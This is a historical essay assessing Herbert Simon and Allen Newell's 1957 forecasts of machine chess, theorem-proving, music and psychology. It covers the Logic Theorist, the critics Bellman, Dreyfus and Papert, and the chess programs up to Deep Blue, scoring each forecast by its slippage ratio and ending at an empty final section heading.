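# Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's forecasts of machine chess, mathematics, music, psychology and labor, 1957–1965

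## The 1957 speech and the programs it rested on

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were American researchers who helped found artificial intelligence. In a 1957 speech, Simon, speaking for both of them, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. In 1960, and again in a 1965 book, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Writers still quote these forecasts, often as a warning against overconfidence about AI. Some of the predicted events did happen, decades after the deadline, and it is not obvious how much credit a forecast deserves for that.

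By 1958 Simon was Professor of Administration and an associate dean at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Newell was on the staff of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and also lectured at Carnegie, according to the biographical note to Newell and Simon in *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*. Their constant collaborator was J. C. (Cliff) Shaw, the RAND programmer who got their ideas running on a computer. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recount in *The Research of Allen Newell* that, as a physics freshman, Newell took every class taught by George Polya, the mathematician who wrote *How to Solve It*, a book on reasoning by rules of thumb. From the autumn of 1955, Newell worked steadily at using computer simulation to understand the human mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024).

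Simon gave the speech on 14 November 1957 at a banquet during the twelfth national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The society's journal published it early in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to a note in the paper, Simon presented it but its content was joint work. The note cites as precedent the verse in Genesis where the voice is Jacob's and the hands are Esau's. The forecasts therefore belong to both men, although the text uses "I".

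### What Simon told the operations researchers

Operations research is the use of mathematics to run organizations, for example to decide how much stock to hold or which job to schedule first. Simon complained that it had so far dealt only with the easy part of management. In extracts from the address that the blog Conversable Economist reprints, Simon divided problems into two kinds. A well-structured problem is one that people can state explicitly and in numbers, and can solve with known and feasible methods of computation. All other problems are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, needs words rather than numbers, and someone judging the quality of a school system has only a vague goal. For many practical problems, and Simon said most, no workable algorithm exists even if the goal is clear.

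Simon reported that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems too. They did this by heuristic search, which means trying only the options that rules of thumb mark as promising, with no guarantee of success. Similarly, a chess player can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so he considers a few promising moves and accepts that the best one may not be among them. Simon told the audience that he and Newell now had the elements of a theory of such problem solving, and that the theory served both to understand people and to program machines.

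The programs Simon could point to dealt mostly with problems where the goal is clear and only the algorithm is missing. In logic and chess, the rules are exact and anyone can check whether a solution works. The sick-leave policy and the school system are hard for different reasons, so a program that proves theorems is little evidence that a program could handle them. Two of the four predictions, about music and psychology, depend on judgments much more like those needed for the policy and the school system.

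### The Logic Theorist

The best evidence in the speech was the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that searched for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reports that the three started with chess and turned to geometry in October 1955, but soon switched to logic because it didn't require them to simulate diagrams. Before they had a machine version, Simon's wife, children and graduate students acted out the parts of the program by hand. The program produced its first proof on a computer, RAND's JOHNNIAC, in August 1956.

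The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started with a handful of axioms and had four methods for reaching new statements from them. Substitution replaces the variables in a known theorem with expressions that turn it into the wanted one. Detachment proves B by proving A when "A implies B" is already known. Forward and backward chaining prove "A implies C" through an intermediate statement, B. Forward chaining finds a known theorem that A implies B and then tries to prove that B implies C, while backward chaining starts with a known theorem that B implies C and tries to prove that A implies B.

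Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, give a short example. The task is to prove "p implies p", that is, if a statement is true then it is true. The program has "(p or p) implies p" as an axiom and has already proved "p implies (p or p)". The search then goes like this:

1. The program tries substitution. It finds no known theorem similar enough to "p implies p" to be worth altering, and gives up on this method.
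2. It tries detachment, so it needs a known theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)". The axiom "p implies (q or p)" can supply one. Put not-p in place of q and the result is "p implies (not-p or p)". In *Principia*, "not-p or p" is just the definition of "p implies p", so the line becomes "p implies (p implies p)". That leaves A to prove, and A is simply p. But p stands for any statement at all, including false ones, so there is no proof of it. This is a dead end.
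3. Later it tries chaining forward. It already has "p implies (p or p)", which gets it from p as far as "p or p". What remains is to get from "p or p" back to p.
4. It takes "(p or p) implies p" as a new problem and tries substitution again. This time the statement matches an axiom, and the proof is complete.

Dead ends like the one in the second step are common in a search by rules of thumb, which is useful only if it goes wrong much less often than blind search does. Before trying a substitution, the program computed a rough description of each theorem (the number of levels, different variables, and places for variables) and ignored theorems that did not resemble the target. As a result, it tried substitution in only about a tenth of the theorems it held. The main exhaustive procedure that Newell and colleagues devised as an alternative would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years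 to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

In the main experiment they gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia*, in order. It proved 38 of them, or 73 per cent. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took between one and five minutes, and a few took from 15 to 45. Order mattered a great deal because it determined which theorems the program had in memory. The program proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but failed with only the axioms. Given the axioms and theorem 2.03 as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Having more theorems sometimes slowed the program down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems in memory, because they led to so many dead ends, and only 15 with the axioms and a single helpful theorem.

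Anyone can now roughly check this record. Moews and Shrager repaired the code that Newell and Simon published in 1956, which until then people had only acted out by hand, and it proved 40 of the same 52 theorems. A teaching version from 1963 gave 33 correct proofs and two doubtful ones. The version that proved 38 was a third one, from 1957, and Newell and his colleagues do not seem to have stated its time and memory limits, so an exact match was unlikely. Accounts of the set-up also disagree. The 1958 paper describes a program that could use only the theorems it had itself proved, while Moews and Shrager, following a 1957 report, supplied every earlier theorem whether or not the program had proved it, which makes the task easier. Still, 38 seems credible for a program of this design.

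The program's most famous result, its proof of theorem 2.85, lies outside the 52, which end at theorem 2.64. Theorem 2.85 states that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. The theorem is simple. If p is true, the conclusion holds immediately, and if p is false, both halves of the theorem reduce to "q implies r". Whitehead and Russell, who had to work from their axioms, took six steps and used three earlier theorems, according to the Stanford computer scientist Pratt (2011) in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* The Logic Theorist found a shorter and more direct proof. Retellings often count this proof among the 38, as Shrager (2026) did in March 2026 in an earlier paper also titled *Executable Archaeology*.

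Simon was proud of the program and wrote to Russell about it on 2 October 1956, enclosing the paper on the "Logic Theory Machine", according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 3085* (2014). When Simon showed him the new proof of 2.85, Russell "responded with delight", a phrase Moews and Shrager take from the historian Pamela McCorduck. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a note on the proof. A working-paper version from January 1958 lists "L. T." as first author, ahead of Newell, Shaw and Simon. One story is that the journal would not publish a proof with a computer program as co-author. Another is that the editor saw no interest in a new proof of such an elementary theorem, but Pratt found no confirmation of this in the book usually cited for it.

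The program had improved on a published proof, which Pratt believes no program had done before. But the theorem was old and elementary, and people had chosen it, so the result was only a first step toward the important new theorem that Simon was about to forecast.

### The rest of the evidence

Simon was open about how little there was. The claims were "very strong assertions", and successful programs for heuristic problem solving were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, the passages reprinted by Conversable Economist mention these:

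- a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen with which a computer learned to tell figures of the letter O from figures of the letter A
- a computer that designed small standard electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the final design
- a program that played "a pretty fair game of checkers"
- several programs that knew "the rudiments of chess"

Simon also mentioned music composed by the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois. He cited "a competent judge" who said it was interesting to listen to. Work on language translation was under way elsewhere.

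The theorem prediction extended the work on the Logic Theorist. The psychology prediction also rested on that program, which Simon and Newell were using to predict how people behave when they try to prove theorems. The music prediction extended the composing done on the ILLIAC computer. The chess prediction had the weakest basis, because the existing program played only at a beginner's level and Simon predicted that a computer would be the best player in the world within ten years.

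Simon said he based his forecasts on these developments and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". The forecasts depended mostly on the second ground, but in November 1957 the first machine proof was only fifteen months old, a short period from which to extrapolate ten years. Newell and colleagues had also reported a reason to expect slower progress: the running time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step in a proof. If the time multiplies with every step, a faster computer can find proofs only a few steps longer, and important theorems tend to have long proofs. The program would have needed much better rules of thumb, and nobody could know in 1957 how quickly those would come.

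### The four predictions as printed

The address introduces the predictions as things "to be realized within the next ten years", and then repeats the phrase "within ten years" in each one. The substance is as follows:

1. A digital computer "will be the world's chess champion", with one exception: "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
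3. A digital computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. "Most theories in psychology" will take one of two forms: computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Copies of the fourth forecast differ. The text at Conversable Economist stops after "qualitative statements", but an online post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, has the full ending, "about the characteristics of computer programs". Without those words, the forecast would have been close to true on the night of the speech, because psychologists had been writing theories as qualitative statements since long before there were computers. Under the full version, a theory in words counts only if it describes the mind as a program of some kind. The full version therefore predicted a change, though a smaller one than in the paraphrase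 that most psychological theories will *be* programs.

Simon then went further. He said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and predicted that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This prediction can't be scored because it has no deadline. The 1960 and 1965 claims about work are in a way versions of it with deadlines.

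### Terms for scoring the forecasts

A resolution criterion is the condition that must be met for a forecast to count as fulfilled. People who run forecasting contests write it down in advance and name who will decide whether it has been met. Simon and Newell did neither, so readers have to infer the criterion from the printed wording, and it depends mostly on a few words.

The chess forecast includes the condition "unless the rules bar it". If the chess authorities never let a machine play for the title, one reading is that the forecast lapses and is neither right nor wrong. Another is that Simon and Newell were predicting strength of play, and added the clause only to guard against a technicality. The second reading seems closer to what they meant, but it requires estimating who would win instead of looking up who holds the title.

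The words "important new" similarly restrict the theorem forecast. "New" excludes another proof of a known theorem, such as the one for theorem 2.85. Judging whether a theorem is "important" requires a mathematician's opinion, and Simon did not say whose. The computer must also "discover and prove" the theorem, so a program that only checks a human conjecture would not fulfill the forecast.

The music forecast is the only one of the four that specifies who decides whether it has come true. The music must be "accepted by critics", so the forecast is as much about reception as about music. A beautiful piece that no critic reviewed would not fulfil it, and neither would a piece that critics found merely clever, because they have to grant it "considerable" value. The forecast doesn't specify how many critics must accept the piece, or whether they should know that a machine wrote it.

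The psychology forecast was about "most" theories in psychology, so it could come true only if more than half of them took the predicted form. A few brilliant programs would not be enough, however influential they were. To check the forecast, someone has to decide what counts as a theory and then go through the journals.

Because of words like these, each forecast can be read strictly, with every qualifying word of the printed version having to be met, or leniently, with the gist being enough. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, over six games. Apart from the date, this satisfies the lenient reading of the first prediction, but it does not satisfy the strict one because, as *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* points out, the match was not for the world title.

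Simon said "the next ten years" to a live audience on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was 14 November 1967. Some writers count from the printed version instead. *What Is a Computer?* (2013), a University at Buffalo course page by the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, gives 1968 for the chess prediction.

For a forecast that comes true late, the slippage ratio measures how late. It is the number of years the event actually took divided by the number of years the forecast allowed:

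slippage ratio = (year of the event − year of the forecast) ÷ years allowed

Dividing the years a prediction took to come true by the years forecast gives a ratio of 1 for an event that arrives on time and less than 1 for an early one. If Deep Blue's victory counts, the chess prediction took 40 years instead of 10, so its ratio is 4. A ratio is more useful than a plain count of years for comparing forecasts of different lengths, because an error of thirty years is large for a ten-year forecast but small for a 300-year one.

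A prediction that has not come true has no ratio yet, only a minimum that grows each year. By December 2026, 69 years after the speech, that minimum is 6.9 for any of the four predictions still unfulfilled. How a prediction is read can therefore matter more than the arithmetic. The chess forecast was off by a factor of four on the lenient reading. On a strict reading that requires the title itself, whether or not the rules let a machine compete for it, Deep Blue's win does not count, and the forecast is still unfulfilled.

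## Objections made before the deadlines, and the replies

### Bellman's letter of 1958

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where Newell was on the staff, objected within months of the speech. The journal *Operations Research* received his letter on 20 March 1958, according to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) offered "Never make negative predictions" as a mocking rule for anyone who hoped to win honor as a prophet, and called it the Principle of Optimism.

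The joke has some logic to it, because a single counterexample can at any time refute someone who says machines will never do a thing, while someone who says they will can always ask for more time. The joke is a fair criticism of Simon's claim that machines would match the range of the human mind in "a visible future". It works less well against the four forecasts, because Simon and Newell gave them a deadline, after which anyone could call them wrong.

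Bellman's summary of the forecasts already differed from the printed wording. In the passage that Acquisition Talk reprints, he describes a prediction that most of psychology would come to depend on computers. Simon had predicted that most *theories* in psychology would be programs or statements about programs, which is a much stronger claim. Bellman's version would be true if psychologists merely used computers to run their experiments and statistics.

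Simon and Newell (1958) responded in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, which the journal printed directly after Bellman's letter. They took him to be calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered the three charges in turn. Only the charge of incorrectness could be settled by waiting. A forecast that comes true is still irresponsible if its makers lacked good grounds when they made it. The evidence in the speech was thin, so Bellman had a case for calling the predictions irresponsible, whatever happened by 1967.

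### Milder doubts, 1961 to 1964

Other sceptics thought the optimists were probably wrong about the pace but did not rule out the goal. Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, reprints part of a 1961 panel discussion in which several of these sceptics spoke. One of them, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, began by admitting that he was no expert on computers. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, told him that his picture of the subject was static and already out of date. Marvin Minsky, another founder, then offered some bets, including one that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, would eventually read printed letters faster than a person could.

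Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He added that people enjoy talking about future events that nobody can prove won't happen, and that he didn't know what was coming. Simon and Newell had answered the question about waiting by setting a ten-year deadline. Pierce's other point was a stronger objection to their forecasts, because the lack of proof that a computer can't become chess champion is no reason to expect that one will within ten years.

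Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel and placed himself slightly nearer the optimists than Pierce was. He granted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate any machine, including the brain if the brain is a machine. But he cautioned that imitation usually makes a machine much slower, and that the programmer has to describe exactly what to imitate, which nobody could do for the brain. Computers were good at long calculations but clumsy at pattern recognition, judgment and insight. Shannon suspected that efficient machines for such tasks "may require a different type of computer than any we have today".

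These doubts count most against the psychology forecast, which needed the kind of exact description of thinking that Shannon said was missing, and less against the chess forecast, since the rules of chess are exact. But in 1963 Shannon wrote that heuristic programming, the method Simon and Newell were using, was in its infancy and that he expected "remarkable advances" in it over the next ten or twenty years. He also thought that predictions about technology are usually too conservative. He placed the problem of machines that might outsmart people and take over "a long way in the future".

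In October 1964, three years before the deadline, Simon still thought the 1957 forecast was justified, according to Burck's (1964) *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?* In the same article, Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program regularly beat him, was more cautious. He said that no chess program yet played much better than an advanced novice, because the game was complex and nobody had put in enough time or thought.

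John Kelly of Bell Labs and Oliver Selfridge, whose work on recognizing letters Simon had cited in the speech, compared AI researchers to pioneers at the edge of a new continent. The pioneers had so far tried their axes only on twigs. They could in principle cut down any tree, but some trees might be miles thick, and the continent might be impossibly wide. They did not see "a river of molten lava", which would have shown at a glance that they had brought the wrong tools.

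### Dreyfus's case against the forecasts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought he could already see signs that the forecasts would fail. He gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964 and published a paper based on it, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965. Near the start of the paper, he quotes all four forecasts and hopes that AI researchers will meet in November 1967 "to measure their vision against reality".

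Dreyfus began with chess. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a reduced board, and in 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two passable amateur games. Newell, Shaw and Simon described their own, more elaborate program in 1958. That year they also wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give the power needed to find an important theorem and compose significant music. In October 1960 their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus concluded, two years before a computer was supposed to be world champion, that no program could yet play "even amateur chess".

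Progress toward the theorem forecast was no better. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program that proved theorems in geometry, had predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not doing so. The cybernetician Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's program for what he thought was a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Dreyfus traced that proof back to Pappus, around the year 300.

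He concluded from cases like these that early success on simple tasks, or poor work on hard ones, was generally followed by diminishing returns. Machine translation was his clearest example. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field, explained that the early progress was misleading because researchers had quickly solved a large number of easy problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

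Slowing progress did not show that the remaining problems would be hard to solve with the same methods. Dreyfus needed a separate reason for that, and he had one for chess. Nobody had found rules of thumb that cut down the possible lines of play without throwing away good moves or leaving too many to search. He argued that human players avoid this problem by first noticing that some part of the board looks interesting or weak, and only then counting out the moves there one by one. Programs did the counting out but had nothing that corresponded to the noticing. If he was right, better counting might never add up to master play.

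Dreyfus argued that if any movement toward a goal counts as progress, then "the first man to climb a tree" has made progress toward the moon. It is uncertain who thought of this comparison first. Simon credited it to Bellman, whose letter came seven years before Dreyfus's paper, but Dreyfus credited no one. He may have picked it up at RAND, where Bellman worked and Dreyfus gave his talk, or he may have come up with it himself.

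The logician Hao Wang also made the Logic Theorist look weaker by writing a program that proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Dreyfus took this as evidence that heuristic search had little to do with the early successes. But Wang's result is also a problem for Dreyfus's argument, because it shows that when one way of programming a digital computer does badly, another may do much better.

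Dreyfus's objection to the psychology forecast was about evidence. Newell and Simon had compared the steps of their General Problem Solver, a successor to the Logic Theorist, with what a person said aloud while working on the same logic problem. They reported a match with five exceptions. In one of them, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which nothing in the program could do. Newell and Simon treated such gaps as details for a better program to fill. Dreyfus replied that the gaps were evidence against the theory, and that they looked like details only to someone who already assumed that people think in the discrete steps of a computer. This is a good objection to treating the theory as established, though a rough first model with five known faults is normal in a young science.

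### The methods of the day and digital computers as such

Dreyfus's paper makes a modest claim and a bold one, and doesn't clearly separate them. The modest claim is that the methods of the mid-1960s were running out. Dreyfus made it carefully, writing that only experiment could show how far faster machines, better programming languages and cleverer heuristics would go, but that the slowdown suggested the boundary "may be near". This was enough to challenge a ten-year forecast. With two years left, chess programs still played badly, and nothing in the record pointed to the sudden acceleration required for the prediction to come true.

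One bold objection was that digital computers could never make significant progress on chess, hard mathematics or everyday language. That progress would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. The objection was wrong at least about chess, since Deep Blue was a digital computer.

Dreyfus's paper also provides grounds for answering its own bold claim. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle play chess by calculating everything and simulate a brain by solving the equations for its physics. He dismissed the second possibility because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. These limits of knowledge and computing time are much like Shannon's two conditions, and both can change.

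Muehlhauser reads the paper more charitably. He thinks "digital computer" is often shorthand for a digital computer programmed with the techniques of the time, and notes that Shannon and others used such terms loosely too. This reading makes much of the argument defensible, but it does not fit every passage. Dreyfus says outright that machines able to handle everyday, unstructured tasks "could not be digital computers" and would need a different design.

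### Papert's reply and the chess game

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote the longest answer. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968) is a draft memo dated January 1968, two months after the deadline, and its tone is scornful throughout.

One of Papert's best replies was to Dreyfus's argument about betting on horse races. Dreyfus had argued that a bettor may need to know whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Such facts are endless, so a machine that tries to check them all will never finish, and one that leaves some out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that people leave facts out too, and will sometimes do worse than another person or even a machine. Dreyfus's argument shows only that a computer can't be infallible, and nobody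 had promised that it would be.

Papert also caught Dreyfus in an arithmetic mistake. Dreyfus had written that checkers programs did well and chess programs badly because in checkers one can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert assumed just five legal moves per turn, fewer than the usual seven or so. Twenty moves then give about 95 trillion sequences, and a computer that needed a few microseconds for each would take centuries to play a game. Checkers programs had to be selective too, so the two games differed only in degree. Dreyfus also never asked what a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do.

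Papert complained that the evidence for a slowdown was out of date. Most of the programs in the 1965 paper came from an anthology of early work published in 1963, and the chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. He also thought a field could look stalled to outsiders when it had only matured, as aviation did when engineers stopped building whole airplanes and began to specialize.

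Papert defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of keeping quiet about the chess program's failures and then, in a 1962 article, of giving the impression that the chess forecast had nearly come true. Papert pointed out that the article reported on people who followed a set of rules for finding checkmates, and announced no new chess machine. Four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon called the existing programs "mediocre" in print, in a passage that Dreyfus himself quotes. Papert was right about this, but he did not argue that ten years had been a reasonable estimate. He thought the main barriers were money and the shortage of talented people, and that a truly intelligent system would have to be very large. These views suggest that the 1957 forecast should have allowed far more than a decade.

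In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. The newsletter *SIGART* printed the moves, and its only comment was the line about amateur chess from the 1965 paper. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had made no prediction. He was right about the wording, and a program from 1967 can't refute a statement about 1965. However, he had used the weakness of those earlier programs as evidence that a boundary was near, and within two years a program was good enough to beat him. It used a form of heuristic search, looking a limited number of moves ahead and considering mainly the plausible ones, so the method could be improved further than he had thought.

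Papert then posed a dilemma for Dreyfus. If Dreyfus said that Greenblatt's program was not significant because it was no world champion, he was denying only that machines could be superhuman. If he said it was significant, his way of locating the boundary had failed. The dilemma counts against Dreyfus's general theory, but it doesn't support Simon and Newell's forecast. They had set the standard at world champion themselves, and one win over an amateur is almost no evidence that a program could meet it.

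Simon still enjoyed the story decades later. He told Stewart (1994), in the interview *Herbert A. Simon*, that Dreyfus had seemed pleased about the ten-year-old ("A pretty bright one, I should add") and had then lost to Greenblatt's machine. He also said his own program was meant to explore how people play chess rather than how a computer could. That may explain why it played badly, but it makes the 1957 forecast of a champion harder to understand.

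### Which critics a careful reader should have believed

Muehlhauser tried to work out whom he would have trusted at the time. He had expected to side against Dreyfus because he doubted that a philosopher from the continental European tradition would have much of value to say about AI. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 paper, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had barely answered the paper and had often misrepresented it when they did. He was much less impressed by the attack on AI that Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published in 1961, and he stopped reading it after four chapters. Taube relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, without explaining why the same limits would not apply to human brains.

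Muehlhauser estimated that with fewer than 15 hours of study, spent mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce, especially after Dreyfus's paper appeared. He admits that nobody can read the paper today without knowing how the next fifty years went. He was also asking about AI with general human-level ability, which is a bigger goal than winning a chess title or proving a theorem.

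Of this group, Shannon seems the best guide to the four forecasts. He doubted the machines of his day for reasons anyone could check, expected the methods to improve, and never said digital computers couldn't do the tasks. A reader who followed him would have expected most of the predictions to miss their 1967 deadline, but wouldn't have ruled out their coming true later.

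## A computer as world chess champion by 1967

The chess forecast is the easiest of the four to check, because chess has game results and player ratings. Simon and Newell knew the task first-hand, since they were writing a chess program with Shaw in the years around the speech.

### How the Newell, Shaw and Simon program chose a move

In his interview with Stewart, Simon worked out how quickly the possibilities in chess multiply. With about 20 moves available at each turn, there are 400 possible positions after one move and a reply, and 8,000 after the next move, which is already too many for a person to consider. Simon said that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities. He and his colleagues wanted a program that would consider just as few.

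They built it around goals of the kind a beginner finds in a chess book, such as keeping the king safe, not losing pieces, controlling the center and bringing pieces into play. The program chose a move in three stages:

1. Each goal had a move generator, a routine that proposed moves serving that goal. The generator for the center might propose advancing a central pawn, without checking whether the pawn would be safe there.
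2. The program then analyzed each proposed move. It looked at the opponent's replies and its own answers until the position was quiet enough to judge, and it judged the result by all the goals. A move that was good for the center but lost a knight would fail here.
3. It compared the move's value with a level that counted as acceptable, and played the first move to reach that level. It did not go on looking for a better one.

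Simon called the last step satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. He had used the same idea to explain how managers make decisions. Gobet (2001), a psychologist who had worked with Simon, counts satisficing among the ideas that the chess program allowed Simon to state exactly, in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*.

The design was weak because the program could never play a move that none of its goals proposed. Simon's later experiments with the psychologist Bill Chase suggest how much chess knowledge it lacked. In them, people saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. Grandmasters placed 24 or 25 pieces correctly and weekend players six or seven. When the pieces were arranged at random, the grandmasters did hardly better than anyone else. They had been recognizing familiar groups of pieces, and the 1958 program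 had only a short list of goals in place of that knowledge.

As a result, the program played badly and lost to a ten-year-old. When Stewart asked how well it had played, Simon answered, "Not well." It had never played a tournament game when Hans Berliner, a chess master who later became world correspondence chess champion, read the articles about it and laughed at the forecast. In a memoir reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he recalls seeing nothing in the program's play that resembled a master's, let alone a champion's.

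Selective search did better on a narrower task. In the 1960s Simon and George Baylor, a student and strong player, wrote MATER, a program that looked only for forced checkmates. It considered only powerful moves, never more than 100 of them, and still found most of the famous combinations in chess books, some about eight moves deep. But a check leaves the opponent few legal replies, so the program had little to search. Most positions in a game allow many more replies, and a champion has to play those well too.

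### Mac Hack VI at the deadline

In 1967, the strongest evidence for the forecast came from MIT. Richard Greenblatt began writing Mac Hack VI, the program that beat Dreyfus, in mid-November 1966, working on it between other projects. According to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, an article on a blog about the anthropology of technology, his colleagues took a 60-pound teletype by taxi to a Boston chess club on 21 January 1967. A telephone line connected it to the computer across the river. The program, entered as "Robert Q.", lost its first game to Carl Wagner, a national master, in 55 moves. By the end of the weekend it had lost four games and drawn one.

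A chess magazine's report of the event, reprinted by Chess for All Ages (2017), gave it a provisional rating of 1239. That put it in Class D of the American system, the level of a strong social player. The report credited it with a couple of pretty combinations but called its play "extremely erratic" and very weak in the endgame.

Greenblatt kept improving the program, and later that year it won its first tournament game against a person, who was rated about 1500. It also took a prize for Class D players. In a ChessBase article, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer quotes Greenblatt's recollection that its best results were a draw with a player rated 1880 and a win over one rated 1720. Its best performance rating, which measures results in a single event, was 1820, and Greenblatt believed its official rating was 1523. The Chess.com article *MacHack Attack* gives its record in four tournaments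 in 1967 as three wins, twelve losses and three draws, with a year-end rating of 1493. In *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, a review of Greenblatt's paper, Kuck (1968) called the program the first to play "a creditable amateur tournament game".

The world champion in November 1967 was Tigran Petrosian of the Soviet Union. The international federation did not yet publish official ratings, but a figure of about 2650 is reasonable for him. Ratings are designed so that the gap between two players predicts the weaker player's score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half:

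expected score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap was roughly 1,160 points, for which the formula gives Mac Hack about one point in every 800 games. Using its best performance rating of 1820 instead, the gap is 830 points and the program could expect one point in about 120 games. These figures are rough, because the formula is unreliable for such unequal players and American and international ratings don't match exactly. But they show that the forecast was far off, even on a lenient reading. The best program in the world was an average club player.

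### The matches that followed, and the slippage ratio

A computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in November 1988, 21 years after the deadline, when Deep Thought defeated Bent Larsen of Denmark. Students had built the machine at Carnegie Mellon, Simon's university. The next year Garry Kasparov, the world champion, easily won both games of a short match against it.

IBM hired members of the team, and their next machine was Deep Blue. Kasparov beat it 4–2 in February 1996, although he lost the opening game. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the return match 3½–2½. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws.

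One narrow win did not prove that the machine was the better player. Kasparov had not been able to study its recent games, while its team could study hundreds of his. He suspected that people had intervened in the second game. IBM denied this, refused a rematch and dismantled the machine. In 2003 Kasparov drew two matches against other programs. The doubt ended in Bonn in 2006, when Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary two-processor computer, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 without losing a game. No major match of this kind has followed. Schaeffer rates today's best programs at almost 4000, more than a thousand points above any human player.

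From the speech by Simon and Newell to Deep Blue's win on 11 May 1997 is 39.5 years, which makes the exact slippage ratio 3.95. The choice of event makes some difference:

| Event counted as the forecast coming true | Date | Years from the speech | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer wins one game at normal speed against the reigning champion | February 1996 | 38.2 | 3.82 |
| A computer beats the champion in a match | May 1997 | 39.5 | 3.95 |
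| A computer beats the champion in the last major match | December 2006 | 49.1 | 4.91 |
| A computer holds the world title | Not by December 2026 | 69.1 so far | At least 6.91 |

The ratio stays between about 4 and 5 if the forecast is counted as fulfilled when a computer beats the world champion. It falls outside that range only if the forecast meant that a computer would win the title.

### Whether a computer ever became champion

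The printed forecast was that a computer would *be* the world's chess champion. Kasparov's title was not at stake when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997, and he remained champion until Kramnik beat him in 2000.

Chess also had two world champions in 1997. Kasparov had broken with the international federation four years earlier, and Anatoly Karpov was its official champion. Even if Kasparov had staked his title, Deep Blue would have won only one of the two. Kramnik had reunited the titles a few weeks before he played Deep Fritz, so their match in Bonn was a clearer test of strength. But he too remained champion afterwards, and no computer has ever held the title.

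People close to Simon tended to soften the wording. Gobet says the prediction was that a program would *beat* the champion within ten years, as does Baylor in a reminiscence on the Chessprogramming wiki. Deep Blue's win fits that version except for the date. Simon's summary for Stewart kept the stronger wording, "chess champion of the world".

Both Gobet and Baylor also leave out the exemption, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Berliner remembered it, although he dated the speech a year too early. The exemption does not excuse the forecast's failure. In 1967 the organizers in Massachusetts let Mac Hack play once it had joined their association, and the national federation made it an honorary member. The international federation did not have to decide whether a machine could play for the world title, because none was good enough.

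The exemption matters more after 1997. Computers were then strong enough to compete for the title, but the championship was, and still is, a contest between people. If that amounts to barring computers, the exemption excuses the lack of a computer champion, but it doesn't make the forecast correct. If the forecast was about strength of play, as seems likely, it came true sometime between 1997 and 2006.

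### Simon's explanation for the delay

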